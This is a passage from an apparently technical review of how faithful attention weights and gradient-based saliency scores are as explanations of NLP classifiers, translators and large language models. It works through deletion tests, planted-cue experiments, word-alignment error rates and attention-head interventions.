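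They then sorted texts by how often the model classified them correctly over five passes through the training data. It got easy texts right every time, ambiguous texts two or three times, and hard texts never. Agreement was highest on ambiguous texts in all four datasets. On the subjectivity data, the correlations were 0.28 for easy texts, 0.48 for ambiguous ones and 0.40 for hard ones. Tying raised agreement in every group. On SST, for example, agreement rose from 0.24 to 0.57 for easy texts and from 0.36 to 0.63 for ambiguous ones.

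Their explanation resembles saturation. When the model classifies a text confidently, small changes to the words barely change its internal representation. They also suggest that an easy text often contains several words that would each justify the label. Agreement was lower on the texts the model learned most reliably, so low agreement is a poor warning that a prediction may be wrong.

The study has no independent measure of accuracy. Jukić and colleagues acknowledge that judging saliency methods by their agreement assumes most of them are close to the truth, which they cannot verify. Retraining also produces a new network, so even if the methods describe that network well, their agreement does not show whether a heat map of the original is accurate.

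### Removing attention weights until the decision flips

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, ran a deletion test on the attention layer. Working down a ranking of the attention weights, they set weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and counted how many they had to remove before the predicted class changed. The classifiers had five or ten classes and were trained on questions and reviews. Some had attention over words, and others had a final attention layer over sentences.

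They compared ranking the attention weights by size with ranking them at random, by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each weight, and by that gradient multiplied by the weight. Attention usually beat the random order. But in all 16 models whose hidden states mixed information between words or sentences, the gradient order was the first to flip the decision at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order was. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as the gradient or better.

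The gradient order has an advantage in this test because it measures the effect of a small change to an attention weight, and the test makes a large change to the weight. In a two-class model with a linear output layer, the gradient ranks positions exactly as the lexical probe does for the predicted class. The formula for deleting a word in the averaging encoder applies here for any encoder, since the hidden states don't change. The effect of removing a position therefore depends on both attention and the probe, which helps explain why the product of weight and gradient often worked best.

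In the review "the film was a dull waste", removing "waste" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.88 to 0.86, and removing "dull" lowers it to 0.83. So "waste", which gets the most attention, affects the prediction less than "dull", the probe's top word.

Serrano and Smith argue that if removing items in any other order flips the decision with fewer removals, attention does not identify the smallest set of items behind that decision. This holds however the better order was found, and they do not treat the gradient order as the correct one. The argument applies to hidden states, though, not to the words at those positions.

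Flips are also a coarse measure. In the six-word review, removing "dull" and "waste" leaves the probability of "negative" at 0.55, so the decision does not change. It flips only after "film" and "the" are removed too, although those words contribute almost nothing to the original prediction. In Serrano and Smith's recurrent models with attention over words, the decision often stayed the same until a large share of the attention weights had been removed.

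### Removing the words themselves

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, deleted tokens from the text and reran the whole model. The table, calculated from their results, gives the share of tokens they had to delete to flip the model's decision (lower is better), averaged over five datasets and two types of attention.

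| Ranking | BiLSTM | Averaging encoder | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | .56 | .41 | .59 |
| Gradient times input | .41 | .22 | .73 |
| Integrated Gradients | .33 | .22 | .55 |
| Leave-one-out | .42 | .36 | .44 |

The BiLSTM result fits Jain and Wallace's argument, since attention agrees least with the other methods and requires the most deletions. The pattern does not hold in the averaging encoder, where attention agrees closely with the size of gradient scores but still requires almost twice as many deletions. Nor does it hold in BERT, a transformer, where gradient times input does worse than attention.

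The test favours scores with a sign, which can rank words that support the predicted class first. Attention weights have no sign, so they cannot distinguish these words from words that support another class. When Chrysostomou and Aletras multiplied each attention weight by its gradient, which adds a sign, only 17% of the tokens had to be deleted for the averaging encoder. Attention therefore does poorly on this test partly because it lacks a sign, rather than because it picks the wrong words.

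They also changed the models by multiplying each word's contribution by a learned score that ignores context. In BiLSTM models, when words were deleted in order of attention times gradient, the share of tokens that had to be removed to flip a decision fell from 44% to 20%. But deleting only the word with the most attention flipped 4.8% of decisions, down from 6.2%. The new score may do some of the weighting that attention did before. Whether such a change makes a model easier to explain can depend on which score is used.

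In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) masked 10% of the tokens, then 20% and so on, and measured how fast performance fell, rather than using flips. Gradient-based methods did best on this test. Their overall score, which combines masking with four other properties, including agreement with human annotations, depended greatly on how the gradient vector was reduced to one number. For BERT on e-SNLI, multiplying the gradient by the input entry by entry scored 0.80 when the researchers took the size of the resulting vector and 0.36 when they averaged its entries. Random scores got 0.20.

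### Planted cues

Deleting words tests a model on damaged text. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, instead decided in advance which words would matter. They invented new tokens, inserted them into copies of real texts and made them determine the label. In the simplest version, one token meant class 0 and another meant class 1. They then trained classifiers on a mixture of original and altered texts.

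These classifiers labelled new texts containing the cue with at least 99.7% accuracy, while classifiers trained only on the original data scored 50%. The retrained classifiers must therefore have used the cue. The table shows how often each method ranked the single cue token first.

| Method | BiLSTM: SST | IMDB | Toxic comments | BERT: SST | IMDB | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | .95 | 1.00 | .37 | .99 | .99 | .99 |
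| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | .29 | .59 | .41 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | .99 | 1.00 | .29 | .59 | .41 |
| LIME, 3,000 masked texts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | .98 | .99 | 1.00 |

In the BiLSTM, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and LIME all find the correct word, the cue, and so they had to agree. If two methods rank the cue first in shares p and q of the texts, they pick the same top word in at least p + q − 1 of them. For gradient size and LIME in BERT on SST, this means they agree on at least 97% of the texts.

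Two methods can agree with each other and still be less accurate than a third that disagrees with both. In BERT, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline had identical results to two decimal places on all nine combinations of dataset and cue, so they almost certainly chose the same tokens. On SST, both missed the cue in 71% of texts. Gradient size found it in 99%, so it can have shared a top token with gradient times input in at most 30% of texts.

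Both methods could be wrong for the same reason. They measure how the output changes as a word's vector gets longer or shorter without changing direction, but BERT rescales its input vectors before the first attention layer, which may cancel much of that change. Using BERT's mask token as the baseline improved Integrated Gradients' score to 0.71 on SST and 0.99 on IMDB.

Methods that found a simple cue did not always find harder ones. Bastings and colleagues also made the label depend on a token only if a second token was present. On IMDB, gradient times input in the BiLSTM found only 35% of these cue tokens, down from 100%, while gradient size in BERT still found 87%.

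The study did not test attention, and each result comes from a single training run. Jukić and colleagues add that planted cues establish the correct ranking for only a few artificial tokens, not for the other words. The evidence against gradient times input in BERT is still fairly strong, because the deletion and planted-cue tests agree.

### Unnatural text and how to avoid it

In deletion tests, as with leave-one-out, damage to the text can itself change the output. However, Atanasova and colleagues cite earlier work in which models stayed confident after most of their input was deleted, even when the few remaining words looked like nonsense to people.

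One reply is to train the model on altered texts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a chosen set of changes to the input. The scores must predict the effects of those changes, and the changes must be valid for the model. For masking, this means that the model's training data included masked texts.

Bastings and colleagues' results suggest that LIME is moderately more accurate when it masks words with a token the model saw in fine-tuning. In BERT, LIME found an average of 83% of the cue tokens when it used the unknown-word token, which had appeared in fine-tuning, and 78% when it used the mask token, which had not.

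Serrano and Smith's method changes only the attention layer, so it avoids damaging the text but tests only hidden states. Another option is to retrain the model after each deletion, though Jukić and colleagues consider this too computationally demanding. They recommend using several imperfect tests together.

### Deletion tests on large language models

Deletion remains a standard test for current models. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) replaces the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens with zeros and measures how far the probability of the correct next token falls. It then repeats the test with only the top-ranked tokens kept. The models include versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with up to 32 billion parameters. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) removes whole sentences from prompts to Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. Its graph-based approach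 improved on five existing methods in all 40 tests, by 11% on average.

Removal tests are harder to interpret for language models, which may be able to answer without the prompt. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that removing important sentences had a limited effect for every method, because models can produce plausible text from memory. A small effect therefore doesn't rule out that the model used the sentence when it was present.

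Softer forms of deletion remove only part of each token's information. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) shows that a method may do better on these tests simply because its scores are higher on average, which leaves more information in the altered prompt. The paper corrects for this by making every method keep the same expected amount of information.

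*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) extends the approach to a model's internal features, comparing their SHAP scores with measured causal effects rather than with other methods' scores. Correcting for the number of comparisons eliminated most of the apparent links between scores and effects. Scores calculated for individual inputs predicted the direction of an effect better than global scores did, but were not reliably better at predicting its importance.

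### Disagreement between correct answers

Different tests of accuracy can also rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies four such tests to six language models.

The classifier in the earlier example scores "negative" at 0.9 for "dull", "waste" or both, and adds 0.1 for "slow". Suppose a review contains all three words, and one explanation names only "dull" while another names only "slow". Keeping only the named word gives a score of 0.9 for "dull" and 0.1 for "slow", so the first explanation looks better. Removing "dull" doesn't change the score, because "waste" is still there, but removing "slow" lowers it by 0.1, so by this test the second explanation looks better. Both results are correct, because the first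 test measures whether a word is enough for the decision and the second measures whether the full score requires it.

Jukić and colleagues assume that a trained model has only one true ranking of words for each decision, so when methods disagree, at least one is wrong. That follows only if the methods measure the same thing. Sarpong and Commey point out that a plain gradient and a SHAP score measure different things.

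This defence is weak for planted cues, because a method that misses the only word that decides the label is hard to excuse. In ordinary reviews, where several words support the same label, a researcher has to check each score against what it is meant to measure, which doesn't require the methods to agree. A leave-one-out score should match the effect of removing a word, and a gradient should match the effect of a small change to the word's embedding.

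## Translation, where human word alignments give an outside check

Translation comes closer to having a right answer than film review classification, where for most reviews nobody can say in advance which words the classifier ought to use. People can usually agree on which source word corresponds to a translated word such as "film", and they can mark it without looking at the network. Researchers can use these marks to judge attention weights and gradients separately, instead of only comparing them with each other.

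Translation also multiplies the number of scores, because each output word has its own set. A 20-word sentence with an 18-word translation has 18 sets of 20 scores.

### Alignment error rate

*Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (Li, 2022) defines a word alignment as a set of pairs of positions, each linking a source word to a word in its translation. Some words have several links, such as the German "übermorgen", which corresponds to the English "the day after tomorrow". Others have no clear counterpart, so annotators often separate "sure" links from "possible" ones.

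The usual measure is the alignment error rate. Let S be the set of sure links, P the set of sure and possible links together, and A the set of links that a method proposes. With vertical bars for the number of links in a set,

alignment error rate = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

The rate is 0 if A contains every sure link and nothing outside P, and 1 if none of the proposed links are in P. Researchers usually turn scores into links by linking each output word to the source word with the highest score. The measure therefore depends only on the top source words, like 𝒜 with an exact match.

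Suppose the German sentence is "der Film war öde Zeitverschwendung" and the translation is "the film was a dull waste of time".

| Output word | Human link | Kind of link | Method's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | der | sure | der |
| film | Film | sure | Film |
| was | war | sure | Film |
| a | Zeitverschwendung | possible | Zeitverschwendung |
| dull | öde | sure | Zeitverschwendung |
| waste | Zeitverschwendung | sure | Zeitverschwendung |
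| of | Zeitverschwendung | possible | Zeitverschwendung |
| time | Zeitverschwendung | sure | Zeitverschwendung |

The method proposes eight links. Four of them are among the six sure links, and six are in P, so the error rate is 1 − (4 + 6)/(8 + 6), or 28.6%. The two mistakes are the links for "was" and "dull".

A method that must link every output word to a source word cannot always reach an error rate of zero. If the annotators had given "a" no link, even a method that linked the other seven words correctly would have an error rate of 7.1%. Researchers often train a second translator in the opposite direction and merge the two sets of links, which removes some of these forced errors.

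### Gradients in three kinds of translator

Ding and colleagues compared attention with gradients in an LSTM, a convolutional network (which combines neighbouring words through layers of small filters) and a transformer. The models translated between English and German, French or Romanian, in both directions. The training sets had 1.9 million sentence pairs for German, 1.1 million for French and 0.4 million for Romanian, and people had aligned the words in 508, 447 and 248 test pairs respectively. Each model had to produce the human translation word by word, so that the researchers could check its word alignments against the human ones.

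They computed word saliency as gradient times input, separately for each output word, and kept its sign. They also tested an earlier score by Jiwei Li and colleagues (2016), which averages the absolute values of the gradient's entries and so measures only its size.

They computed both scores with and without SmoothGrad, a technique from computer vision. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times, computes the score for each noisy copy and averages the results:

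smoothed score = (1/n) Σ_i score(x + ε_i)

Here x is the input and each ε_i is a fresh sample of normally distributed noise. Ding and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 to the word embeddings and used n = 30.

The function f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x) shows why averaging can help. It rises steadily apart from small ripples, but its slope, 1 + 5 cos(50x), varies between −4 and 6. Depending on the exact point, a plain gradient could make the input look harmful or up to six times too important. The average slope over many copies of the input with noise of this size is close to 1, which matches the general rise.

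The table gives the error rates for German to English, in per cent. Lower is better.

| Score | Convolutional | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 38.5 | 42.8 | 53.4 |
| Attention, smoothed | 40.2 | 47.3 | 55.8 |
| Gradient size | 39.0 | 41.0 | 51.1 |
| Gradient size, smoothed | 40.7 | 39.4 | 36.4 |
| Gradient times input | 33.1 | 47.5 | 77.7 |
| Gradient times input, smoothed | 27.3 | 31.4 | 36.4 |

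Smoothed gradient times input had a lower error rate than attention for all three designs and all six translation directions. The margin ranged from 2.6 points (convolutional, English to French) to 22.8 (transformer, French to English). Smoothing the attention weights in the same way made them worse in 14 of the 18 cases, so adding noise was not enough by itself.

Ding and colleagues tuned the amount of noise on the transformer with 30 of the German–English test sentences, so the figure of 36.4 may be slightly too good. They used the same setting everywhere else, and the improvement appeared there too.

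### Gradient saliency is not one fixed standard

In the transformer, gradient times input did far worse than attention without smoothing (77.7 against 53.4, where lower is better) but far better with it. Smoothing also reversed the order of the two methods in the LSTM. A researcher who used the unsmoothed gradient to judge attention in these networks would be relying on a standard that matched the human alignments less closely than attention did.

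The plain and smoothed versions of "gradient times input", both applied to the same transformer, must also disagree about many words. Changing one link alters the numerator of the error rate by at most 2. If the test data have about as many sure links as output words, the gap between 77.7 and 36.4 means that the two versions chose different source words for at least 41% of output words.

The poor result in the LSTM translator is a reason for caution about Jain and Wallace's test, but it doesn't overturn their results. It may not carry over to BiLSTM classifiers, where plain gradient times input reliably found simple planted cues. There is more reason for caution with transformers, because the same score often missed such cues in BERT.

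Ding and colleagues think their score works better than gradient size because it has a sign. In one German sentence, the word "nur" ("only") had a large gradient for the output word "should", although the human translation left "nur" out. The signed score was strongly negative, meaning that "nur" made "should" less likely. A person would not align a word with an output word it makes less likely, so an alignment score should rank such words low.

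The results for the convolutional network and the LSTM fit this explanation, because the smoothed signed score beat the smoothed size by 13.4 and 8.0 points, respectively. In the transformer, the signed score was much worse than the size before smoothing, and the sign made no difference after smoothing. Noise in the gradient seems to have mattered more there than the sign.

### What attention cannot distinguish

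Ding and colleagues used an example with two possible next words to show that part of attention's error is unavoidable, because the weights are the same whichever word comes next. The German sentence "Gestern sah ich den Film" can become "Yesterday I saw the film" or "I saw the film yesterday". The first output word corresponds to "Gestern" in one translation and to "ich" in the other, so the source word with the highest weight can be right for only one of them.

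This limitation matters most when the model must produce a human translation that it would not have chosen. Ding and colleagues therefore ran a second test on the models' own translations. These had no human alignments, so the researchers built a reference from automatic alignment tools, treating links found in both directions as sure and the rest as possible.

Attention's error rate for German to English fell to 27.4 in the convolutional network but was still 50.2 in the transformer. Smoothed gradient times input had error rates of 13.7 in the convolutional network and 26.6 in the transformer. The two tests use different references, so the drops are hard to interpret exactly, but forcing the transformer to produce someone else's translation cannot explain most of attention's errors.

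The transformer's attention weights were wrong more often than the convolutional network's, even though they were more concentrated on average. The large weights were often on the wrong words.

### Weight on the end of the sentence

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, trained a six-layer German–English transformer and used the same 508 human-aligned test pairs. For many output words, the largest attention weight was on the final full stop or the special token that marks the end of the source sentence. Three kinds of error involving these final tokens made up 60.6% of all errors in the best layer.

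In a transformer, the weights apply to value vectors, which the attention layer computes from the hidden states. The output of one attention head at step t is

z_t = Σ_j α_tj v_j

where v_j is the value vector for source position j. The network then adds the combined output of the heads to the decoder's current state, which carries information about the words already translated.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that the value vector of one final token was close to zero. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to an end token whose value vector has length 0.05, and 0.2 to a real word whose vector has length 2. The end token contributes a vector of length 0.04. The real word contributes one of length 0.4, which is ten times as long, even though it gets a quarter as much attention.

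A large weight on the end token therefore lets the model add almost nothing from the source, so the next word depends mainly on the translation so far. All five copies of the model, trained from different seeds, learned to use a token this way, but one used the full stop instead of the end token.

One of Ferrando and Costa-jussà's German test sentences addresses "Kolleginnen und Kollegen", which is "ladies and gentlemen" in the human translation. After "ladies and", the word "gentlemen" is easy to predict without the German. To check what the model relied on, they added noise either to the source words or to the words already translated, and measured how much the probability of the next word varied. The earlier English words had a large influence on "gentlemen", and attention to the source went mostly to its final tokens.

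They also counted how often each type of word gave more than half its attention to the final tokens. The share was 49.1% for prepositions and similar words, 33.9% for particles, 24% for nouns, 12.4% for verbs and 6.8% for numbers. They conclude that grammatical words do this more often because they depend more on context. Their figures only partly support that, since articles and similar words (9.4%) and auxiliary verbs (4.5%) had lower shares than nouns.

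### Correspondence between words and use by the model

Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude that attention aligns words poorly but largely explains the model's predictions. Both can be true because an alignment records which words correspond, not which words the model used. For example, a person aligns "gentlemen" with "Kollegen". If the model predicted "gentlemen" from "ladies and", a score that correctly showed little use of the source would count as an error against the human alignment.

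Ferrando and Costa-jussà also read the attention at each step as an alignment for the word that had just entered the decoder, instead of the word it was about to produce. This lowered the best error rate from 47.7 to 29.8. But the word that had just entered was already fixed, so these weights could not have helped to choose it. They avoided this reading in their main analysis because it is less informative about how the source affects the output.

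A low error rate doesn't show that a score is faithful, either. GIZA++, a statistical alignment tool from before neural translation, had an error rate of 21.0 for German to English, lower than that of any score in Ding and colleagues' comparison. It belongs to the same family as IBM Model 1 and learns only from sentence pairs. Because it uses no information from the translator, its links can't show what a particular translator did.

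Even so, the smoothed gradients reveal something about what the translators had learned. When Ding and colleagues merged the links from both directions, the convolutional translators reached error rates of 22.3 for German and 27.2 for Romanian, compared with 21.4 and 27.9 for GIZA++. Nobody had trained these networks to align words, but the alignment information must have come from them, because the gradients have no other source.

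Ferrando and Costa-jussà's evidence shows that heavy attention to a near-zero value vector coincides with little use of the source, which is a narrower claim than "largely explains". Their detailed comparison of attention with the source's influence covers one sentence, and they did not test whether changing the attention weights changed the prediction. All their models translated from German to English. Someone who saw only a heat map would find a dark full stop and could easily conclude that it mattered. To read the map correctly, they would also need to know the lengths of the value vectors.

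Accounting for the near-zero tokens removes many errors. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà ignored the final tokens and used the highest weight among the rest, the error rate fell from 47.7 to 39.3, not far from the 36.4 that Ding and colleagues got with smoothed gradients in their transformer. Their attention baseline was 53.4 because they used the last layer rather than the best one. These figures come from separately trained networks, but they suggest that the choice of layer and the final tokens account for most of the gap between attention and smoothed gradients.

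Ding and colleagues advise against using alignment to rank saliency methods. An error can occur because the translator has not learned which words correspond, because the saliency score fails to recover that correspondence, or because the alignment is ambiguous, and their experiments could not separate these causes. They suggest simpler tasks with a clear answer, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

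### Giving the scores to a student translator

Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, replaced the human alignment with a practical test. If a set of scores captures how one translator connects source and output words, it might help a second translator produce the same output. The test has four steps:

1. A trained "teacher" translator processes a source sentence and its human translation, and an attribution method scores every source word for every output word.
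2. The researchers rescale the scores for each output word to between 0 and 1, which gives a map of the sentence pair.
3. They train a new "student" translator on 220,000 sentence pairs, inserting each map into its attention layers.
4. At test time, the student receives a new source sentence with its map and has to produce the translation.

The researchers compared eight methods. Six were attention, gradient size, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP. The other two, Value Zeroing and layer gradient times activation, had not featured in the older disputes. Value Zeroing replaces one word's value vector with zeros and measures how much the model's internal representation changes. Layer gradient times activation multiplies gradients by hidden states in the last encoder layer instead of by the word embeddings. For the gradient-based methods, they reduced each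 word's vector to its length, so even gradient times input lost its sign.

They tried adding the maps to the student's raw attention scores, multiplying the two, averaging them, and replacing the scores with the maps. Multiplying worked best, and the table gives its BLEU scores, where higher is better. The first three columns use Marian, a translator with about 74 million parameters, as the teacher. The fourth uses mBART, which has 610 million. In the last column, the student had to reproduce Marian's translations instead of the human ones.

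| Map given to the student | German, Marian | French, Marian | Arabic, Marian | German, mBART | German, Marian's own output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.7 | 26.1 | 54.6 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 55.8 | 66.4 | 39.0 | 75.4 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.8 | 54.1 | 68.7 | 51.4 | 74.2 |
| Layer gradient times activation | 37.7 | 42.1 | 57.5 | 32.2 | 70.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 35.4 | 40.1 | 54.2 | 28.8 | 67.3 |
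| DeepLIFT | 34.2 | 37.7 | 54.2 | 28.4 | 66.3 |
| Gradient size | 33.8 | 37.9 | 54.2 | 28.4 | 66.6 |
| Gradient times input | 33.7 | 37.6 | 54.1 | 28.2 | 66.5 |
| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 33.5 | 48.1 | 24.9 | 59.7 |

Attention and Value Zeroing came first in every column, followed by layer gradient times activation, and GradientSHAP came last. This nearly reverses Ding and colleagues' ranking, in which smoothed gradients beat attention everywhere. But the eight methods did not include SmoothGrad, and unsmoothed gradients were at best slightly better than attention in Ding and colleagues' transformer. GradientSHAP also averages over noisy inputs, so such averaging does not guarantee a useful map.

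### Maps that can reveal the answer

The student's BLEU score rises from 27.0 to 55.8, which is too large a gain to be an ordinary improvement in translation. It is possible because the maps come from the correct translation, which the student is supposed to produce. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is idealised and use the BLEU scores only to rank methods.

Even the ranking has a problem, because a map can help the student by revealing the translation instead of explaining how the teacher produced it. In an extreme case, a map could encode each output word's dictionary number. The student could learn to decode the numbers and translate perfectly, even though the map wouldn't show which source words the teacher had used.

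Attention maps can carry such information even though the weights at one step don't depend on the word chosen at that step. The weights at the next step do depend on it, so every output word except the last can affect later weights, and the student receives the whole map before it starts.

In two control experiments, random maps lowered the German score from 25.8 to 23.0, and maps with large values near the diagonal lowered it to 21.6. Adding an arbitrary map therefore does not help, but the controls do not rule out that the original maps leak information about the translation, because neither kind of control map was computed from it. Using the teacher's own output instead makes the test more relevant to faithfulness, but those maps are also computed from the text that the student must produce.

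The ranking also depends on where the map is inserted. The results above come from the student's encoder, whose attention relates source words to one another. The natural place for a map between source and output words would be the attention that connects the decoder to the source, but most maps inserted there made the German translations worse. With multiplication, layer gradient times activation scored best at 28.6, Integrated Gradients reached 28.5, and attention fell slightly below the baseline at 25.6. Replacing the student's weights with the teacher's attention lowered the score to 15.7.

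Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the fixed maps interfere with the student's translation when it departs from the reference. If the student uses a different word order, the scores for the fifth reference word may no longer suit the fifth word it produces. This is plausible, but it also means that a method's success depends both on how well the map describes the teacher and on whether the student can use it.

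A further experiment supports this. The researchers trained another transformer to reconstruct the maps from the sentence pairs, and checked how many of the top three source words it recovered for each output word. For the maps from Marian, this overlap had a correlation of 0.88 to 0.97 with the student's BLEU score across the eight methods. The correlation was only 0.27 to 0.56 when they measured how closely the whole distribution matched. The top few words therefore seem to matter most for the student. But attention maps may also do well because they are easy for another transformer to imitate.

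mBART's attention gave high weights to the last source token for every output word, much like the weight on final tokens in Ferrando and Costa-jussà's models. Inserting the attention map by multiplication still raised the German score from 26.1 to 39.0, but the other three ways of inserting it lowered the score to between 24.2 and 25.0. The remaining weights evidently held useful information, but the student could use it only when the large weight on the last token did not dominate.

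### Raising the attention of single heads

Language models now do much of the work of specialised translators, and they have hundreds of attention heads. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) asked whether the amount of attention a head gives to a relevant word predicts the effect of increasing that attention.

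Their main test is whether the model translates pronouns correctly. English "it" can become "er", "sie" or "es" in German, depending on the gender of the noun it refers to, which may be in an earlier sentence. The model scores several translations that differ only in the pronoun, and it is correct if it gives the right one the highest probability. They took one head and one relation at a time, such as the relation from the German pronoun to the noun it refers to, raised the head's attention for that relation to 0.99, and measured the change in accuracy.

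They compared two ways of predicting this change. One was the head's average attention for the relation, and the other was a gradient with respect to the attention weight, which estimates how a small increase in the weight would affect the choice between the right and wrong words. The table gives the Pearson correlations with the measured change. The last two columns include only cases where raising attention improved accuracy.

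| Model and test | Attention, all cases | Gradient, all cases | Attention, improved cases | Gradient, improved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 1.7B, German pronouns | .05 | .28 | .16 | .70 |
| EuroLLM 9B, German pronouns | .02 | .42 | .38 | .71 |
| Gemma 3 1B, German pronouns | .05 | .42 | .14 | .67 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, German pronouns | .05 | .13 | .10 | .75 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, French pronouns | .05 | .05 | .18 | .83 |
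| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, German verbs | −.10 | .08 | .01 | .88 |

Average attention had almost no linear relation to the effect of increasing it. Gradients did better in the EuroLLM and Gemma models, but only slightly better or no better in Qwen across all cases. The comparison again depends on the statistic. Attention and gradients had about equal Spearman correlations in EuroLLM 1.7B (0.18 and 0.17), while the gradient's correlation for German pronouns in Qwen rose to 0.31.

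The high values for improved cases need careful interpretation, because nobody knows which cases will improve until after the experiment. Maka and colleagues separate these cases because a fall in accuracy can have a different cause. The weights of a head add up to one, so raising one weight lowers the others. The model may then lose information it needed from another word, and the gradient for the raised weight does not capture that loss.

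The gradient is still useful for deciding which heads to test. For EuroLLM 9B, testing every head and relation would have taken 5,824 GPU hours, while testing the 3% with the highest gradients took 175.

The model may still use highly attended words even though the correlations for attention are low. If a head already gives a relation 0.9 of its attention, there is little room to increase it, and if the model already chooses the right pronoun, an increase cannot improve that choice. Lowering the attention tests more directly whether the model needs it.

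Maka and colleagues adjusted the attention of a few heads in EuroLLM 1.7B. One head gave much of its attention to the English pronoun just before the model produced the German one, which is the link a human aligner would mark. They set this attention to values from 0.01 to 0.99, and accuracy on the German pronouns stayed within the margin of error. They suspect that other heads perform the same function, so the model doesn't depend on this one. It may also matter that "it" has no gender, so the gender of the German pronoun has to come from another word.
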